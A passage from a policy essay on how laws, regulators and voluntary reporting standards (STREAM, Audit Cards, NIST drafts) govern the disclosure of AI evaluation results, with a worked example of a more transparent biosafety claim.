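
Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company that gives it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A table of selected results can be incomplete even if every number in it is right. But the provision covers only what a company gives the Commission, so it does not apply to a launch post.

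### Three similar state laws

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a company can comply by putting all this in its system card. The law does not require companies to disclose the harness, the checkpoint or the number of attempts, so the long system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish exceed the legal minimum.

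The transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to others, and giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count. A company that keeps its most capable model for internal use, as Anthropic planned to do with Model 2, does not have to publish a report on it. The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain that summary through a records request.

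Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. An analysis by the California Legislature lists late changes that removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception for statements made in good faith. Another draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not require audits.

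New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, the amendment that gave it its present form, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its disclosure rules closely follow California's. The most promising difference is that the amending bill (New York State Assembly, 2026) lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider additional publication requirements. That office could perhaps require companies to publish their test settings without another law.

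The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare companies and to fill databases like the one in which Reuel and colleagues found many missing settings. But the law does not require the summaries to include those settings.

SB 315 is also the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act. It then reports whether the company "substantially complied", and the company has 30 days to publish a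 redacted copy of the report.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended. That is progress, but a company whose framework promises an easy test can pass the audit by running that test. The audit may be more useful for catching misleading summaries. It covers compliance with a whole section of the Act, including the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor could reasonably compare the published results with the full records. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report, whereas the EU's AI Office receives model reports almost unredacted.

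### Can a true table break the law?

All three states forbid a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

These bans do not cover most launch tables, because mathematics and coding scores are not usually statements about catastrophic risk. For example, Meta's use of an experimental model's Arena rating to advertise Llama 4 Maverick clearly would not have broken them.

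Suppose a company runs ten tests of whether its model can help build a biological weapon. The model reaches the danger level on three, and the company publishes only the other seven as evidence that the model is safe. Every published number is true, but the statement as a whole is misleading in the ordinary sense of the word. If the company chose the seven after seeing the results, it would also struggle to claim good faith.

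Judgement calls would be much harder to punish. OpenAI used a standard statistical correction in its GPT-4 biology study, and the exception seems designed to protect that kind of choice. Anthropic's statement that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" left out the company's doubts but reflected its best estimate. A prosecutor would have to show that leaving out the doubts was unreasonable.

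Outsiders who spot a misleading claim cannot enforce these bans. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger. Those protections matter because outsiders may be unable to detect a misleading summary without help from someone who has seen the full results.

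The fines are also small. A first fine of $1 million would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. The EU could fine the same company €15 million or more.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban would encourage companies to stop talking about catastrophic risk, since a company that says nothing cannot mislead anyone. Large developers cannot stay silent, because they have to publish summaries of their assessments. But the ban could still discourage the warnings that companies sometimes volunteer in interviews and blog posts.

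### 98.3% accurate, on the wrong kind of text

Consumer-protection law is older and covers a much wider range of claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising of any product, including claims about abilities unrelated to catastrophe. The FTC's case against Workado, a small Arizona company, is a useful guide because it concerned an accuracy figure that came from a real test.

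Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, on other text and on a mixture, and published all the results. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the academic results, although its customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing.

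| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy Workado advertised | 98.3% |
| Best overall accuracy on non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text the model caught | 53.2% |

The last two figures differ because overall accuracy also counts human-written texts that the model correctly identified. If half the texts were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the model recognised about 96% of the human texts but missed nearly half of the AI-written ones. In its press release, the FTC presented 53%, the share of AI-written texts the model caught, as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, which made Workado's claim look even worse than the complaint's 74.5% did.

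The FTC alleged that the advertised figure was false, misleading or unsupported. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, the commissioners approved a settlement 3–0, and it became final on 28 August 2025. Workado may no longer make claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that the company must also keep that evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years and, as the FTC describes it, includes no fine. Breaking such an order can lead to fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

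This example comes closest to a penalty for a true but selective score. The FTC only needed to show that Workado had no good evidence for what customers would take the 98.3% to mean, not that anyone had invented the figure. By the same reasoning, a company could face similar action if it advertised a coding assistant using the score of a stronger, unreleased checkpoint.

An ordinary table of benchmark scores from a model launch is harder to challenge. Workado claimed to detect AI text in general, whereas a row labelled "AIME 2025" reports only a score on that exam, and a footnote can narrow the claim further. Vague boasts like "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" are also hard to challenge, because American law generally treats them as sales talk. A settlement also doesn't bind courts in later cases. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025)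 says that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing, though it will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

### Half-truths in a prospectus

Investors can sue over misleading claims themselves, which customers cannot do under the state AI laws. This right became more relevant when Anthropic filed a prospectus saying that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep the statement from being misleading. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake. Rule 10b-5 also covers statements made elsewhere, including in launch posts, but investors must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

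In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a half-truth can violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, but silence alone cannot. It compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. A company that publishes no cybersecurity scores is silent, while one that publishes only its favourable scores is closer to telling a half-truth.

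In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement may be misleading if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that investors would expect to know. Suppose a prospectus said that a company believed its model could not automate research, but did not mention that this belief rested on a staff survey whose lowest possible answer was "below 50%". Investors could reasonably argue that the omission misled them.

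They would also have to show that the missing facts mattered to the value of the shares. A two-point lead on a benchmark probably wouldn't matter, but a hidden danger that could force a company to withdraw its main product probably would. Securities law therefore works best against exaggerations that inflate a share price, and offers much less protection against risks that fall mainly on people who own no shares.

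### A voluntary promise to hire auditors

Some companies have also promised the US government that they will hire auditors. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

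The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline doesn't break the law. The accord could still bring auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires them. But auditors who look only at internal controls, which are a company's procedures for checking its own work, may never examine a test score.

### Who could rerun a test?

None of these rules gives the public enough information to repeat a company's safety test. An outsider would need a full description of the tested system, which the state laws don't require companies to publish. The companies' transparency reports must include the model's release date but don't have to include the date of the test.

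The EU's AI Office is in the best position to check a company's claims. It can obtain access to the model as well as the detailed model report, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. An Illinois auditor will see unredacted records but has no clear duty to run any tests.

Signatories to the Code of Practice promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This does not apply to models considered no riskier than one already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

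With this access, a university group could run its own biological-weapons test on the model and publish a score that contradicted the company's. But the company chooses the criteria for selecting evaluators, and they get access after the model is on sale. The company also promises access to the model, not to its test questions or harness. If the two scores disagreed, the group might be unable to tell whether the company had overstated its case or run a different test.

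## What would a company have to disclose before a safety decision could rest on its claim?

The disclosure laws mostly let companies decide how much detail about a test is enough. Four voluntary reporting standards are more specific, though they were written for different readers.

The most detailed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The 2025 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met about half of the criteria at best.

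Audit Cards, proposed by Staufer and colleagues, focus on the circumstances of a test. Evaluators describe who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They also state their assumptions, for example that criminals could not retrain the model. The researchers surveyed 25 earlier papers on evaluation, and 23 treated assumptions as central. But only 12 of the 20 real evaluation reports they scored acknowledged any.

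Canada's list is much shorter. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, lists five minimum items: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result (including its margin of error), and any conflicts of interest.

The US standards agency, NIST, released a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft is meant mainly for technical staff. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft advises them to give a margin of error and not to apply a result beyond what the test covered. It also warns that a model with internet access may look up the answers. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the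 draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

| Standard | Written for | Most useful addition | What a release decision would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Companies reporting chemical and biological benchmarks | Results that would have changed the company's conclusion | How the company chose and paid its testers |
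| Audit Cards | Anyone reporting an evaluation | Access, payment, review and an expiry condition | Technical detail, which it leaves to other guides |
| Canadian list | Any evaluator | A short minimum, with advice on what to withhold | A result that would stop the release |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Staff running automated benchmarks | Statistics, question-level results and transcripts | Studies of how much a model helps people |

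NIST has started work on the last gap. On 24 November, its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have AI.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM's criteria fall into six groups, and a report can earn no, half or full credit for each criterion. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by a model, so only 19 to 23 usually apply to any one test.

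The first group of disclosures connects the test to a danger. The company describes who might misuse the model, how, and which ability would help them. It also includes a sample question, with dangerous details removed. For full credit, it states which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose those scores before the test. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a score of 55% is worrying.

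The criteria on test construction and marking cover the number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and who marked the answers. If a model did the marking, the company reports whether anyone compared the model's marks with those of human experts. This matters because models can recognise answers from their own family and mark them more generously, according to evidence cited by McCaslin and colleagues.

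For elicitation, the company would have to disclose which version it tested, which safeguards were on, and what testers did to bring out the model's full ability. If it tested only an earlier checkpoint, it would also have to estimate how much that checkpoint differs from the released model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both with and without safeguards. Removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. On two tests in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards scored higher.

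The requirements for results are a margin of error, the number of runs, and scores under other conditions, such as with different tools. The best run can matter as much as the average, because a single dangerous answer may cause harm.

The fifth group covers comparisons with people. Readers need to know who the people were, how long they had, what they could look up and whether they had a reason to try hard. Experts who don't try hard make a model look more dangerous than it is. Comparing a model only with other models can make it look less dangerous than it is, because each model can seem like a small step up from the last even as they all become dangerous.

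The last group of disclosures is the most important for a safety decision. The company explains how the evidence supports its conclusion and what evidence would have changed that conclusion. It also predicts how much the model's performance will improve as people learn to use it better, reports how long its staff had to consider the results, and describes any serious disagreement among them. A company can disclose nearly all of this without revealing any test questions.

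### How much do fifty failures rule out?

A claim that a model can't do something depends on how many times the testers tried and how well they tried.

The 3/n limit also applies to a model that never succeeds. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the model's true success rate is below about 6%. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives 5.8%.

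For some dangers, 6% is far too high, because an attacker can keep trying.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

To get the last column down to 5%, the company would need more than 5,800 failures without a single success.

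These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Five attempts at each of ten tasks provide less evidence than one attempt at each of 50 tasks, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. In the worst case, the 50 attempts provide only as much evidence as ten, and the limit rises from 6% to 26%.

More attempts also can't make up for poor elicitation. The 6% limit applies only to the harness, tools and budget that the testers used.

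The best available evidence is a record of the testers' efforts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, advises outside evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to document each change to their set-up, the reason for it and its effect. If the last two weeks of work raised the score by ten points, more work would probably raise it further. If the score did not rise, the testers had probably reached the limit of their own methods, though an attacker might know better ones.

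### A graded list

Some readers need less than this. ISED thinks disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk and likely effects. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), signed by 18 civil society groups, NFHA similarly asked for stricter standards where AI affects decisions in areas such as housing, loans or criminal justice.

The list below has three levels, for a buyer, a researcher, and someone deciding whether to release a possibly dangerous model. Each of them also needs the items in the levels before theirs.

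| Reader | What the company discloses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Exact version, settings and test date | The product may differ from the system tested |
| Buyer | Scores with the product's normal safeguards on | Refusals make a product less useful |
| Buyer | Competitors' scores under comparable conditions, with the cost per task | A bigger budget can look like a better model |
| Buyer | Margin of error, and how results vary between runs | A small lead may be luck, and erratic tools need more supervision |
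| Buyer | Who wrote, ran and paid for the test | The seller gains from a good score |
| Researcher | Prompts, harness, sampling settings and token limits | Nobody can repeat the test without them |
| Researcher | Result for each question, with transcripts | They expose faulty questions and allow more precise comparisons |
| Researcher | How the marking worked, and how often markers agreed | Bad marking can raise or lower any score |
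| Researcher | Every version and set-up tried, with its score | The best of many results is partly luck |
| Release decision | The danger in question, and the result that would stop the release, both fixed beforehand | The company could otherwise move the limit after seeing the score |
| Release decision | Scores with safeguards removed, and the results of attempts to defeat them | Attackers may get past the safeguards |
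| Release decision | Time spent on elicitation, and whether scores were still rising | A weak test makes any model look safe |
| Release decision | Success on easier tasks of the same kind | It shows that the harness worked |
| Release decision | Highest plausible success rate, and how many tries an attacker could make | A low rate can still be dangerous |
| Release decision | Scores of relevant people on the same test | They show what the model's score means in practice |
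| Release decision | Any training after the test | It may have added abilities |
| Release decision | Staff disagreements, and the time allowed for review | A rushed or disputed conclusion deserves less trust |
| Release decision | When the claim expires | New tools or training can make it false |
| Release decision | An outsider's account of what it checked | The company has an interest in the answer |

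Companies rarely tell buyers how much a model's results vary between runs, although this variation affects buyers directly. If a coding assistant that completes 90% of tasks always fails at the same kind of task, its users can learn to do that part themselves. If it fails unpredictably, they have to check everything. The Princeton University researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability had improved only slightly. They recommend running each task several times, and used five runs themselves.

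Researchers need transcripts because they can't always tell from a score whether the test worked. When NFHA tested models on housing recommendations, people reading the raw output found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

Test conditions can be comparable even when the prompts differ. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but to adapt the prompts when they want to know the most a model can do. A common set-up is usually fairer for a buyer, but for a safety decision each model should get the set-up that suits it best.

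### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a small model and writes, "Our tests found no evidence that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon."

That sentence would be true if one employee had asked the model three questions and it had refused to answer. A version that a decision-maker could use might look like this, with invented figures:

> Model X scores below biology undergraduates on laboratory troubleshooting. We take this as strong evidence that it cannot give a novice expert-level help with making a known biological weapon. We did not test whether it could help to design a new one. We tested the exact version we plan to release, and we have published its hash. For a fixed fee, an outside organisation wrote 200 questions that we had not seen. Its experts marked the answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.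 The model got 31% right (95% confidence interval 25% to 37%). Forty undergraduates with eight hours and web access, but no AI, averaged 44%. Before the test, we told the government's AI institute that we would withhold the weights unless the top of the model's interval was below 40%. The model also attempted 50 different planning tasks and produced no workable plan, so its true success rate could still be as high as 6%. It completed 18 of 20 simpler, harmless tasks in the same format. Four people spent six weeks trying to raise the model's test score. They retrained it to stop it refusing, gave it search tools and tried 11 set-ups on practice questions. This raised the practice score from 22% to 30%, with one point of that gain in the last two weeks. We used only the best set-up on the real questions. Most undergraduates got 120 of the 200 questions wrong, and the model answered 11 of those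 correctly. Of the three outside biologists who examined these 11 answers, two thought that none would remove a serious obstacle, and one thought that two might. We expect better tools to add 5 to 10 points within two years. Our staff had ten working days to consider these results. The institute has seen all the questions, answers and set-ups, and has published its own statement.

This version takes a few paragraphs instead of a sentence and gives readers several grounds for disagreeing with the company. The model passed the company's test, but a gain of ten points would bring its score to 41%. The company cannot recall weights after publishing them, so a cautious decision-maker could reasonably refuse the release based on the company's own figures. McCaslin and colleagues require a forecast of 12 to 24 months for open-weight models, compared with three to six months for others.

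The 11 answers matter because an average score can hide useful help. A model that knows less than a novice overall can still help by solving the problem the novice is stuck on. STREAM's sample text treats a score below that of novices as clear evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill. That is reasonable, but such a score is weaker evidence that the model could not help a novice.

### Objections from companies

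Most of these disclosures would not give away trade secrets, since a competitor learns little from the number of attempts or the undergraduates' average score. Harness designs and the scores of unreleased checkpoints are more sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues would let a company omit sensitive details if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's confirmation in its report. The company should also list the kinds of information it withheld, so that readers can tell if it withheld nearly everything.

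Some details could help people do harm, usually the test questions, the model's answers and the methods for defeating safeguards. ISED suggests describing how evaluators built and checked a dangerous set of questions, perhaps with made-up examples, instead of publishing it. A score can also be risky if it shows criminals which model to try, but selling the model with strong safeguards usually reveals that already.

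Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models. ISED concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of their questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar questions for training. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that also grades models on data reserved for the purpose. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that the programme will start with models that interpret images as well as text. Questions are harder to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can record them. The tester then needs an enforceable promise that the developer will not keep the questions, or has to replace them after each use.

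Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria and found that many took only a few sentences, because a careful tester already has the information. Human comparisons cost more. In one sample, 15 experts receive $200 an hour for up to eight hours, for a maximum of $24,000 before bonuses. Long series of attempts can be affordable too. Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD cost less than $20 a run, so 5,800 attempts at that price would cost less than $116,000. Small developers may not be able to pay for human comparisons, so STREAM lets them show instead that a more capable model scores higher on the same test.

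Delay is a disadvantage when competitors release models every few months. But, as with a registered test plan, a company can reuse most of the material, including the human scores, from one release to the next. The new work is mostly elicitation and interpretation, which a company should least want to rush. McCaslin and colleagues note that staff have sometimes had only hours or days to consider results before a release. STREAM sets no minimum period, but it requires the company to disclose how long staff had.

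The hardest objection to answer is that companies will write their reports just to satisfy the checklist. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether somebody independent had reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two real reports, then clarified the criteria. But they acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if the tests are badly flawed. For example, a company that never compared its automatic grader with human experts can still get full credit by briefly explaining why it didn't.

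A high STREAM score therefore means that a report gives readers enough information to judge the tests, which they still have to do. If the points are added up, a company could score well while revealing almost nothing about elicitation. For a release decision, I would require the report to disclose how the company elicited the model's capabilities, what result would stop the release, and how closely the tested version matches the released one, whatever the report's total score.

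### Who sees the evidence?

Most of these replies depend on showing different information to different audiences. ISED distinguishes three: the public; trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers; and developers, who need the details of a weakness to fix it. In the Model X example, the public would see the rewritten claim, and the government institute would also see the questions, transcripts, harness and rejected set-ups. In July 2026, NIST released draft templates for public AI documentation, which could make companies' public disclosures easier to compare.

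With this arrangement, the public can rely less on the company's word, but it has to trust whoever examined the evidence. The examiner also has to trust the company to some extent, because it can't ask for the results of a test it has never heard of. Public registration of tests and legal protection for employees who report missing results would both make undisclosed tests easier to find.

The outside body must also be free to contradict the company publicly. METR could do this when Anthropic's public risk report in August was worded more confidently than the private version. A regulator that had to keep the private version secret might have known about the difference but been unable to warn anyone.

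A useful confirmation from outside reviewers would specify which records they saw, which tests they repeated, what they could not verify, and whether any withheld evidence weakens the conclusion. "We reviewed the tests and found them reasonable" is hardly better than the company's original sentence about Model X. The reviewers should publish the confirmation themselves. STREAM puts it in the company's own report, so a company could ask several reviewers and print only the most favourable reply.

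Even an honest and independent reviewer can make mistakes, which is one reason to have a second. The company could also publish a hash of the complete confidential file when it makes its claim. Years later, when the model is obsolete and most of the file is safe to release, outsiders could judge the claim and the work of the reviewers who vouched for it.
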